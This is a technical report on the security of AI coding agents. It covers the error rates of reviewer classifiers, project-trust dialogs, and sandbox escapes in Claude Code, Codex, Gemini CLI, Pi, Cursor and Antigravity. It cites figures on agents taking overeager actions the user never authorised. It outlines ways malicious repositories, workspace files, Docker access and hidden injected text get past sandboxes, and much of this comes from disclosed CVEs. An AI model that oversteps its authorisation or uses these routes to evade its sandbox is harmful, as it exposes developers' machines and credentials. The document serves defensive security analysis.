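Refusing whenever there is doubt is safer but blocks more legitimate actions. In Anthropic's figures, the classifier's cautious first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of Anthropic employees' real tool calls. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a session, so a reviewer that wrongly blocks one in twelve would bring back much of the friction it was meant to remove.

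### Published error rates

Most of the published figures come from the companies that sell the reviewer models. *Measuring the Permission Gate* is an exception. It tested Claude Code on tasks where the user's goal was clear but details such as which resources to change were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the main result, a miss rate of 81% across 128 server-administration scenarios.

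| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Sample | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real overeager actions inside Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | Not given | 7% |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous server-administration tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% |
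| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% |

The 17% and 81% figures both concern agents that go beyond what the user authorised, but they come from very different tests. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from real sessions, and with so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The independent study deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so its 81% doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use. Many of the misses in that study were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets these edits through because developers can review them in version control, but an edit to a deployment file can do harm once another program acts on it.

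Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history. People find this hard to judge too. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A classifier's measured error rate therefore depends partly on who labelled the test actions.

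OpenAI reports that Codex's reviewer missed 0.7% of injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The miss rate rose to 9.8% when OpenAI also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of these because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but if users approve by reflex, its agreement with them doesn't prove that the decisions were right.

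Claude Code's classifier did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only 6 that it missed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work.

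Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. With Claude Code's permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier's help. In Codex with full access, 19.03% succeeded, but that setup lacked the sandbox used with Auto-review. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and used their own browser tools instead of the vendors'. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

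In Li's benchmark, 6 of 90 attacks succeeded against a separate model used as a judge. The judge's checks took about six seconds per task.

A separate reviewer is a clear improvement for someone who bypasses all checks or approves prompts by reflex. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A developer can combine the two by leaving routine work to the reviewer and writing "ask" rules for the few commands, such as production deployments, that a person should check carefully.

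## Trusting a project folder, and the settings that then run code

Approval rules and reviewer models check actions that the model proposes. But a repository can contain settings that the harness acts on at startup, before the user types anything or the model produces any output. Whoever wrote the repository, possibly a stranger, chose these settings. The settings can define local MCP servers and hooks, or grant permissions in advance so that later tool calls run without an approval prompt.

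Attackers already use this route. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone a malicious project and trust it in Visual Studio Code. The editor then ran a task defined by the project. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened a compromised project.

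The usual defence is project trust. When the user first opens a folder, the harness asks whether to trust it and ignores the folder's settings until the user agrees. How well this works depends on what the harness loads before the user answers, what it starts right afterwards, and whether the user could tell what they were agreeing to.

### Start-up in Codex CLI

Codex first reads the user's own settings and any system-wide ones. It reads the project's `.codex` folder only if the user trusts the project. Otherwise it skips the project's settings, hooks and command rules. It also skips any MCP servers those settings define, according to *MCP Security in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). AGENTS.md sits outside the `.codex` folder, and OpenAI doesn't list it among the files that Codex skips.

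In a trusted project, Codex looks for a settings file in every folder from the project root down to the current one. If two files conflict, Codex uses the value from the one closer to the current folder. OpenAI's *Config basics* ranks project settings above the user's own, so a trusted repository can override settings the developer chose for all projects.

Even in a trusted project, OpenAI's Codex ignores settings that would redirect its traffic to another server, change the model provider, or set the commands it runs for notifications, and it prints a warning. But the list of ignored settings doesn't include the sandbox mode or the approval policy, and Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* names both among the settings that a project can influence. A developer who trusts a repository may therefore be letting it loosen the sandbox that Codex's other protections depend on. Command-line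 options override project settings, so a developer can keep their chosen sandbox mode by passing it when starting Codex. On company-managed machines, administrators can forbid full access.

Codex starts the project's MCP servers once the user trusts the folder, but the project's command hooks need a second review. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the user must review and trust the exact definition of each hook. Codex stores a hash of that definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and skips any new or altered hook until the user has reviewed it. Hooks from plugins need the same review, but those that an administrator installs do not.

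OpenAI stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks or command rules in version 0.122.0, introduced the hashes in version 0.129.0, and added a full review screen at start-up in version 0.131.0. The hash covers only a hook's definition, not the files it refers to, so if a hook runs a script in the repository, someone can rewrite the script without triggering another review.

### Start-up in Gemini CLI

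Gemini CLI scans a folder before asking the user whether to trust it. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the trust dialog lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills it found, along with any settings that would override the user's own. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as ones that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent folder, or refuse.

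Trusting the parent also covers every folder inside it, including repositories that the user clones there later. This is reasonable for a directory that holds only the user's own work, but a bad choice for a general downloads folder. If Gemini CLI is connected to an editor, it first checks whether the folder is trusted in the editor, and that setting takes priority. A developer who has already trusted the folder there may never see Gemini CLI's list.

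If the user declines to trust a folder, Gemini CLI runs in a restricted mode. It ignores the project's settings and `.env` files, doesn't connect to any MCP servers, and asks before every tool call, even those the user normally allows automatically. It also stops loading custom commands, including the user's own. These limits protect more than Codex's do, but they also disable features unrelated to the project, which gives users a reason to trust a folder just to get their usual setup back.

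According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, Gemini CLI also fingerprints project hooks and warns the user before running one whose name or command has changed, for example after a `git pull`. Codex is stricter and skips an altered hook until the user approves it.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether project trust is on by default. The trusted-folders guide describes it as disabled, while the settings reference lists it as enabled. The *Gemini CLI release notes* describe a change that made folders untrusted by default. The feature is probably on in recent versions, but anyone who relies on it should set `security.folderTrust.enabled` explicitly.

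### Project trust in Pi

Pi added project trust in response to a vulnerability. According to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Pi Agent*, Pi loaded extensions from a project without approval. An extension is code that runs as part of Pi, so opening a malicious repository could run an attacker's code with the user's rights. Version 0.79.0 fixed the flaw by requiring a trust decision before Pi loads project extensions.

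Pi asks whether to trust a folder only if it contains something that could pose a risk, such as project settings, extensions, skills or MCP servers. Users see no dialog for ordinary repositories, which may make them take the other dialogs more seriously. Once the user agrees, Pi also installs any missing packages that the project's settings require, which can bring in code from outside the repository.

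Before the user decides whether to trust a project, Pi loads the user's own extensions, which can settle the decision automatically. A company could use this to trust only repositories from its own server. According to Pi's documentation, Pi also loads context files before the decision, so a stranger's AGENTS.md can reach the model even if the user then refuses to trust the project. Pi warns that project trust does not limit what tools can access, and that content in the folder can still influence the model. Since Pi has no sandbox, refusing trust stops the project's code from starting automatically but does not protect the user from whatever the model later runs.

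| Tool | Before the trust decision | After the user trusts the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | User and system settings, including the user's hooks | Project settings, command rules and MCP servers; command hooks wait for a second review |
| Gemini CLI | A scan that lists what the project contains | Project settings, `.env` files, custom commands, MCP servers and hooks; a warning precedes changed hooks |
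| Pi | Context files and the user's own extensions | Project settings, MCP servers, extensions, skills and missing packages |

### Code that runs before the first prompt

Codex's hook review led Datadog Security Labs to look for other ways a trusted project could run code at start-up. They tested Codex CLI and Claude Code and published the results in August.

The researchers put a small Python program in a repository and defined it as an MCP server in the project's Codex settings. Codex started the program as soon as the user trusted the folder, without needing a prompt from the user or a tool call from the model.

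A malicious repository can therefore avoid the hook review by declaring its program as a local MCP server, which also runs outside Codex's sandbox. The review still helps against a hook that someone adds later, but it would protect users much better if Codex applied it to local MCP servers too.

Claude Code has no such review for hooks, but the researchers avoided hooks there too, since a developer who checks a repository is likely to look at those first. They used the environment variables that a project's settings can define. Claude Code runs Git several times as it starts, to collect information about the repository. The researchers changed a variable so that Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead. That program could then pass each request to the real Git, so the session would continue normally.

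Anthropic could block that variable, but Datadog Security Labs points out that others have similar effects on Bash, Node.js and Python. Any program can attach a meaning to a variable, so a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete. Codex's list of settings that a project can't change is easier to maintain because OpenAI defines those settings itself.

In both tests, the code ran without a model response or an approval prompt, so neither a stricter approval mode nor a reviewer model would have made a difference. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. It also provides a search for suspicious settings, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a repository is safe. Datadog sells monitoring for coding agents, but using a disposable environment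 doesn't require buying it.

### What four trust dialogs tell the user

*TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, examined the dialog that asks users whether to trust a project folder in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four tools had "yes" selected in advance and started the project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted. A developer who cloned a malicious repository and pressed Enter once at this dialog would have run the attacker's program.

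The dialogs gave users very different amounts of information:

| Tool | Warns about MCP servers | Lists them by name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most useful because it gives a careful reader something to check. But whoever wrote the project's settings also chose the server's name, and could call a malicious server "linter" to make it look like a normal part of the project. Users could judge the server better if they saw the command that starts it.

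Claude Code's trust dialog tells users less about the risks than it did before version 2.1. The older dialog warned that a project's MCP settings could execute code and offered to trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The newer one asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But an MCP server isn't confined to that folder, because it runs with the user's full privileges.

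The settings in a Claude Code project can also approve the servers that the project defines. One setting approves all of them, another approves servers by name, and a third allows particular tool calls in advance. Claude Code accepted all three settings from files inside the repository without a further warning.

Adversa did not test Codex, but Datadog did and found the same behaviour. Neither company tested OpenCode, nor did Mindgard, so their results don't show how it treats a project's settings. OpenCode has no sandbox, and its base policy lets most actions run without asking. Until someone tests it, it is safer to assume that opening an unfamiliar repository in OpenCode can run that repository's code, and to open one only in a container or virtual machine.

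### Whether accepting the dialog is consent

Adversa reported its findings to Anthropic, which declined them as outside its threat model. Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for all of a project's configuration. In its view, a user who accepts the dialog has consented to everything in that configuration, including the MCP servers, so a server that starts afterwards is working as intended.

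Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that the consent is not informed. A reasonable person who reads "trust this folder" will think about the code in the folder, not about a program that starts immediately and can read everything in their account.

They also argue that Anthropic treats similar risks inconsistently. Claude Code shows a second dialog, with a warning in red and "No, exit" selected, if a project's settings would turn off its permission checks, but not if they would start an MCP server. A malicious server can act as soon as it starts, whereas turning off the checks only matters once the model proposes something harmful. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and that the second dialog adds a layer of protection for one of them. This doesn't explain why the other part shouldn't have one too.

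Adversa has the better argument about the dialog, because Anthropic had already written a clearer version, and restoring it would not stop anyone from using a project's servers. But clearer wording would have a limited effect. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that was plainly visible, and people who open many repositories will probably press Enter on a detailed dialog too.

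Two of Adversa's other proposals depend less on the user reading carefully. Claude Code could accept settings that approve MCP servers only from the user or an administrator, not from the repository. It could also ask about MCP servers in a separate dialog that defaults to "no", so that pressing Enter out of habit would leave them off.

Users can do this themselves without waiting for Anthropic. Claude Code supports managed settings, which no project can override, and even an individual developer can use them to stop projects from approving their own servers. But Adversa's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security in *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company had rarely seen managed settings configured securely. These settings matter most in headless mode, where Claude Code shows no trust dialog.

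### The line between intended behaviour and vulnerability

The security company NCC Group tried to settle what counts as a vulnerability in a program whose purpose is to run commands. Its July white paper, by the exploit developer Alex Plaskett, covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the paper treats any code execution before the user accepts the workspace as a vulnerability, because the user has not yet agreed to anything.

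Once the user has trusted the folder, the same action may be normal. Flaws at that stage include escaping the sandbox, bypassing a permission prompt, overwriting sensitive files and making unauthorised network connections. If a user chooses a documented mode that skips approval, the paper counts the result as an accepted risk. By this standard, the behaviour Datadog and Adversa found is intended, because the user had already trusted the folder in both cases.

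Several earlier flaws fall on the other side of the line or weakened the trust decision itself. The Claude Code version numbers come from Adversa's summary of Anthropic's fixes.

| Flaw | Tool | What a malicious project could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-61260 | Codex CLI | Start its own MCP server without a trust decision | Project settings load only after the user trusts the folder |
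| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | Start its own MCP server before the trust dialog | 1.0.111: servers wait for the dialog |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | Redirect traffic meant for Anthropic to an attacker's server | 2.0.65: project files can't set the address |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Claude Code | Skip the trust dialog with a setting that turns off permission checks | 2.1.53: the setting no longer takes effect by itself |
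| Project extensions loaded without approval | Pi | Run its own extensions | 0.79.0: extensions wait for a trust decision |

CVE-2025-61260 allowed the attack that Datadog later demonstrated in Codex, but without the user having to trust anything first. Codex started the project's servers outside its sandbox, so running it in a malicious repository put everything the developer's account could reach at risk. By April 2026, Codex had a trust check, which Vaughan describes as its main defence against malicious project settings.

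Check Point researchers found nearly the same flaw in Claude Code. *Research Uncovers Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code* reports that cloning a malicious repository and launching Claude Code in it was sometimes enough to trigger the flaw. Anthropic's fix for CVE-2025-59536 made the servers start only after the dialog, but projects could still approve their own servers, and TrustFall exploited this seven months later.

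Codex, Claude Code and Pi all ran something from a project before asking the user about it. This fits one of NCC Group's main findings. Plaskett concluded that a vulnerability in one agent often also appears in another, because the developers made similar design choices. A team building a new harness can therefore use its competitors' advisories as a list of things to test.

CVE-2026-21852 is different because the attacker doesn't need to run any code. Redirecting the agent's traffic gives the attacker the whole conversation, including any source code the agent has read. NCC Group's paper is mainly about code execution, so its test is less useful for assessing leaks like this one.

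The fix also weakens Anthropic's argument about consent. According to Adversa, Anthropic blocked the setting from project files, and OpenAI also prevents a trusted project from redirecting Codex's traffic. Both companies therefore accept that trusting a folder should not authorise everything in its settings. A local MCP server can do more damage than a redirected connection because it can read the same source code and everything else in the user's account. It would be more consistent to require a decision separate from trusting the folder for both redirected connections and local MCP servers.

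### Changes that arrive after the decision

A folder's contents can change after the user trusts it. Mindgard reported in February that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI still treated a project as trusted after its MCP settings had changed. For example, a developer might trust a harmless repository, and six months later someone with write access might replace the command for one of its MCP servers. When the developer pulls the changes and opens the agent, the new command runs without the agent asking again.

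The attacker might be a new contributor, or someone who has stolen a colleague's GitHub token. This makes the problem harder to avoid than TrustFall, because refusing to open strangers' repositories doesn't help. Mindgard found nine other ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code. Some ran commands, and others leaked data or injected instructions.

All three vendors closed the reports without treating them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its contents as they change, and that developers should rely on pull requests and code review to catch malicious changes. Google classified the behaviour as intended. OpenAI argued that the user had already trusted the repository and that asking again after every change could cause approval fatigue.

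OpenAI's concern is valid but minor here. Mindgard point out that MCP settings and hooks often stay unchanged for months once a project is set up, so most users would rarely see the extra prompt. Code review is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic suggests, because a reviewer may not notice a one-word change to a server's command among forty changed files, or know that the agent runs that command at start-up.

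Other developers have adopted this protection. In 2025, Cursor's editor approved MCP servers by name, so an attacker could change the command behind an approved name. Cursor accepted this as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-54136, with a CVSS score of 7.2, and released a fix thirteen days after the report. When a server's configuration changes, Visual Studio Code also asks users to confirm that they trust the server.

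Mindgard proposes that when the user trusts a project, the agent store hashes of the relevant settings and of any scripts they refer to. If anything has changed at the next start, the agent would show the user the change and wait for approval. Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI would mainly need to use it for this check. Both Codex and Gemini CLI already check for changes to hooks, which makes leaving out MCP servers harder to justify.

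Hashes would not catch every change, because a server that starts through `npx` can download a newer version of its package while the files in the repository stay the same. Naming an exact package version in the settings reduces that risk. Until the agents check for changes themselves, a developer on a shared project can compare `.codex`, `.gemini`, `.claude` and `.mcp.json` with the previous version after each pull, before starting the agent.

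## Files the agent writes that other programs later run

During a session, an agent can write the same kinds of settings files that come with a cloned repository. Sandboxes normally allow this, even though the developer checked and trusted the folder before those files were written. Editors and other developer tools follow instructions in some workspace files, and they do so outside the sandbox with the developer's full privileges. A command that the sandbox would have blocked can therefore still run if the agent writes it into such a file.

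### Which files act as instructions

Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the files that developers should check after an agent has worked in a shared project folder:

| Workspace files | When their commands run |
|---|---|
| Build files, such as `Makefile` and `package.json` | The developer builds the project or installs its dependencies |
| Git hooks | The developer commits, pushes or uses certain other Git commands |
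| Build-pipeline settings | Someone pushes the code |
| Editor settings | The developer opens the project |
| Coding-agent settings | An agent starts or reaches a set event |

Docker advises treating these files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Git hooks need a separate check because they sit inside `.git`, where `git diff` doesn't show changes.

Most of the findings below concern code that runs when a developer does something that doesn't feel like running a program, such as opening a folder in an editor. A developer who runs the test suite after a session knows that this runs code the agent wrote, but one who opens a folder has no obvious moment to stop and check.

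Approval modes have the same gap. In Gemini CLI's auto-edit mode, the agent needs approval to run a command, but it can add that command to a build file without asking, and the developer's next build will run it. Auto-edit users should read changes to build files before building, not just before committing.

### Pillar's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues at Pillar spent several months looking for ways out of the sandboxes in Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Antigravity. They published seven findings on July 20, 2026, sorted into four failure modes.

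In the largest group, which has four findings, a helper outside the sandbox ran workspace files that act as instructions and that the agent could edit. Another finding concerned gaps in the blocklist of Antigravity's Seatbelt profile, which allows anything it doesn't explicitly block. A third failure mode was approving commands by name, as Codex did with Git. In the remaining finding, commands in three of the products could reach Docker, a privileged local service.

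| Product | Trusted component | Vendor's response | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook runner | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-48124 |
| Cursor on macOS | Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 | GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c, CVE-2026-73217 |
| Cursor | Git integration | Fixed in 3.0.0 | No CVE by July |
| Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI on macOS | Docker | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0; OpenAI called it informational; Google called it documented | GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc, CVE-2026-73218 (both Cursor only) |
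| Codex CLI | Git, through a list of safe commands | Fixed in 0.95.0 | No CVE by July |
| Antigravity (two findings) | macOS services and the editor's task runner | Accepted as valid but downgraded | None |

Two of the CVE numbers are newer than Pillar's series. NVD published *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) on August 11, and both list a CVSS score of 7.7.

The hook flaw scores 8.5, the highest of the three numbered Cursor flaws. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor ran hooks from a project's Claude Code settings without asking for separate approval. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) blames how vendors treat compatibility features. When a product adds support for another tool's settings, its security rules may still cover only its own settings. Open-source harnesses face the same risk. OpenHands, for example, reads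 Claude Code's plugin format, so its developers have to protect those files as carefully as OpenHands' own.

In most of its demonstrations, Pillar gave the agent an explicit instruction instead of hiding one in a file. These tests show that the boundary fails once the model complies, but not how often a model would follow hidden text. When Pillar reported the Codex flaw, the first reviewers couldn't reproduce it because the model refused. Fogel's *GitPwned* (2026) argues that a refusal isn't a security control, since the same model may comply on another attempt. OpenAI evidently agreed, since it rated the flaw 8.6 and released a fix four weeks after the report.

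An agent that can write only in the project may still be able to affect the rest of the machine through files that other programs later run. But Cohen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". A sandbox still stops a command from deleting the home directory immediately, and if an attack has to wait in a workspace file, the developer has a chance to find it.

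### How much of this applies to open-source tools

Only two of the seven findings affected open-source tools, and neither was among the four that involved workspace files. Those four depended on helpers built into Cursor and Antigravity, which are complete editors. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI run in a terminal and have no Python extension or task runner of their own.

A developer may have a project open in an editor while a terminal agent works on it, so the editor could run something the agent wrote. By default, Codex keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, but not `.vscode` or Python environments. The risk is plausible but not demonstrated, because Pillar didn't test this combination and Visual Studio Code has its own trust checks. Switching from Cursor to Codex CLI doesn't remove the risk if the developer keeps using an editor that runs things automatically.

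The security company Cymulate described settings files created inside a sandbox and executed outside it earlier in the year, before Pillar did, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, by Cymulate's Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, examines Codex CLI and Gemini CLI alongside Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and finds recurring weaknesses across vendors.

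This route matters less for tools without a sandbox, such as OpenCode, because an attacker who controls the model can often have it run a harmful command directly. Writing the command into a file becomes useful when the user has restricted shell commands but still lets the agent edit files freely.

### Google's reasons for downgrading two reports

Google justified downgrading both Antigravity findings with the weak argument that an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusts a malicious repository.

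Google has a better defence against one of the two findings. In *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, Lisichkin (2026) writes that this attack required the user to turn off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and to let commands run without approval. Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic approval once they tire of prompts, and that those who turned on the sandbox so they could stop worrying are the most exposed. The other attack bypassed Secure Mode itself, so Google can't use that default as a defence.

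Google had not patched either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites Neowin. However, Google had tightened access to some editor settings a month before Pillar published. In strict mode, Antigravity 2.1.1, released on June 22, asks the user before the agent accesses `.vscode`, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* on Google's developer forum. The reply doesn't connect the change to Pillar's reports, and users who leave strict mode off don't get the prompt.

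### Local services that act on a command's behalf

Docker can allow the same kind of escape without the agent leaving a file for another program to run later. Its background service runs outside the agent's sandbox and can start containers that have access to the host's files.

In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) found that such an escape was possible on Macs running Docker Desktop when the agent's sandbox had network access. A command could use Docker to read and write files in the user's home directory. Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to three vendors, and each answered differently.

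Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report. However, it classed the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE because the flaw depended on the user's configuration. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risks. Cohen and colleagues' overview marks the whole issue as fixed, but Lisichkin describes a fix only in Cursor.

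OpenAI's answer is reasonable for Codex's defaults. macOS treats a connection to Docker's socket as network access, which Codex blocks unless the user allows it. OpenAI also told Lisichkin that in its current permissions model, the network proxy blocks these connections unless the active profile allows that socket. But Lisichkin tested workspace-write mode with network access on. Anyone who needs that setting on a machine with Docker is safer turning on the proxy too.

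Google's answer is weaker. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile leaves the network open, so a user who turns on the sandbox and changes nothing else meets Lisichkin's main condition. Its security notes warn that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks", but this general warning doesn't mention keeping the agent away from Docker.

Developers of separate sandboxing tools have made the same mistake. Until July, ai-jail automatically gave sandboxed commands access to Docker's socket whenever it found one. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a user's report that this amounted to administrator access to the host. Version 1.16.0 made the access optional.

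Other services can be just as useful to an attacker. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a microVM but by default forwards the developer's ssh-agent, a background program that holds SSH keys and signs login requests. Code in the microVM can't read the keys but can still log in with them through ssh-agent, so hiding the key files isn't enough. Local MCP servers registered with Docker Sandboxes also run on the host, outside the microVM.

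### Write-protected configuration paths

Codex makes the most dangerous project settings read-only inside the sandbox. Bolin added this protection for `.codex` in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/protocol* before Codex supported settings inside a project. The change also included tests to check that a process inside the sandbox can't alter Codex's settings or a Git hook. Adding the protection first was the right order, because doing it later can allow flaws like the one in Cursor's hooks.

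Users can extend the list. An example permission profile from OpenAI also makes `.devcontainer` read-only, and a developer who uses Visual Studio Code could do the same for `.vscode`. The agent then needs permission even for legitimate changes to those directories, as it already does for commits.

A list of protected paths covers only the files that someone thought to include. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-26268* records that before version 2.5, Cursor let a sandboxed agent write to Git settings that could run code outside the sandbox. Pillar later found that Cursor protected the usual location of those settings, but Git can store them elsewhere. Cohen (2026) argues in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that a sandbox has to protect whatever Git treats as its settings, regardless of the file name. Codex does some of this by following a `.git` file to the folder it points to.

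The opposite approach is to deny all writes except to approved paths. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, considers this stricter but expects it to break real work in the first week. Blocking even a few common folders can disrupt work. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, an Antigravity user reported that the sandbox blocked everything listed in the project's `.gitignore`, including the Python environment and installed JavaScript packages. One of the user's workarounds, commenting out the contents of `.gitignore` between commits, also removed the protection.

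### Approval for changes that can trigger execution

A harness can instead ask the user before the agent changes a file that might run code. Cohen proposes that Cursor ask before running a hook from the workspace, and that the prompt show both the command and the file it came from. For Git, he suggests that an editor keep a newly detected repository's helpers off until the user confirms they trust the repository.

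These prompts should add little to approval fatigue, because most projects rarely change their hooks or editor tasks. Build files are harder to protect this way, because an agent may edit `package.json` many times in a normal week, and users would soon stop reading the prompts if every edit triggered one.

The check also has to cover shell commands. If a harness requests approval only when the agent uses its editing tool, a script can change the same file without approval. Codex avoids this because its sandbox blocks the write, whichever program attempts it, and the agent can then request wider access.

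### Running helpers under the agent's limits

Cohen thinks running hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's own commands would be a stronger fix. The agent would then gain no extra access by putting a command in a hook. But a hook that needs the network or a file in the home directory would stop working until the developer granted it access.

Only the maker of the program that starts the helper can confine it. Cursor can confine its own hook runner, but Codex CLI can't confine a Python extension in the developer's editor. For that kind of extension, *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) suggests turning off the automatic search for Python environments. The developer then has to select the environment by hand, which is a minor inconvenience in most projects.

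Lisichkin would go further and stop editors from automatically running settings that an agent wrote. An editor would need to know which files the agent wrote, and few developer tools record this. Cohen and colleagues recommend that they do, and Pillar sells a product that does.

### Keeping the agent away from local services

Blocking Docker disrupts little in a project that seldom uses it, but much more when the work is building container images or testing against a database in a container. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, describes the choice as either approving Docker commands by hand or no longer letting the agent finish the job.

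Docker Sandboxes avoids that choice by running a private Docker service inside a microVM. The agent can build and start containers without reaching the host's Docker service, but it can't use the images and containers the developer already has there. This protects the host from the agent's containers, but not from files the agent writes to a directly mounted project folder. A changed build script or editor task in that folder appears on the host immediately.

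Clone mode closes most of that gap by giving the agent its own copy of the repository. The agent's files don't reach the developer's editor until the developer fetches the commits and checks them out, and the agent can't change Git's hooks or settings on the host. However, the developer can't see edits live and has to fetch and review them separately. The agent can still read the original folder, including any `.env` file in it.

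## How tools handle untrusted text

In most of Pillar's demonstrations, the researchers told the agent directly what to do. A real attacker usually has to reach the agent through text it reads while working for someone else. A harness can't block all of this text, because the agent needs most of it to do its job.

### Where the text comes from

| Route | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
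|---|---|---|
| Source code and comments | Contributors and the authors of dependencies | When the agent opens the file |
| READMEs and other documentation | Contributors and the authors of dependencies | When the agent explores a project or looks up a library |
| Issues, pull requests and their comments | On most public projects, anyone with an account | When someone asks the agent to fix or review one |
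| Web pages | Anyone | During a search or download |
| Tool output, such as test logs | Whoever wrote the code that ran or the data it processed | After each command |
| MCP tool descriptions | The server's developer | Before the agent calls any tool |
| Context files, such as AGENTS.md | Contributors | At the start of a session |
| Skills | Whoever published the skill | When a task matches the skill |

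MCP tool descriptions, context files and skills are especially useful to an attacker because the harness presents them to the model as guidance. An attacker who hides a command in a test log instead has to make it look like something the agent should act on.

Untrusted text may also be hidden from the user. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in issues or READMEs, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 cases, of which 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers run to sort issues, review code or build the project. The search excluded visible instructions and covered only a small sample of comments, so the true number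 is higher.

Sometimes the attacker is a project's own maintainer. AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, reports that the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added undisclosed instructions for coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but other agents did not.

### Why models can't reliably separate data from instructions

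A coding agent's harness combines its own instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool into one sequence of text, and the model bases its next action on the whole sequence. Language models have no equivalent to the way a conventional database can keep commands and data apart. A program sends the database the command and the user's text separately, and the database never runs the text.

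Harnesses label the parts of the model's input, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page. But this is a learned tendency that no software enforces, and its strength varies with the model, the task and the wording of the injected text.

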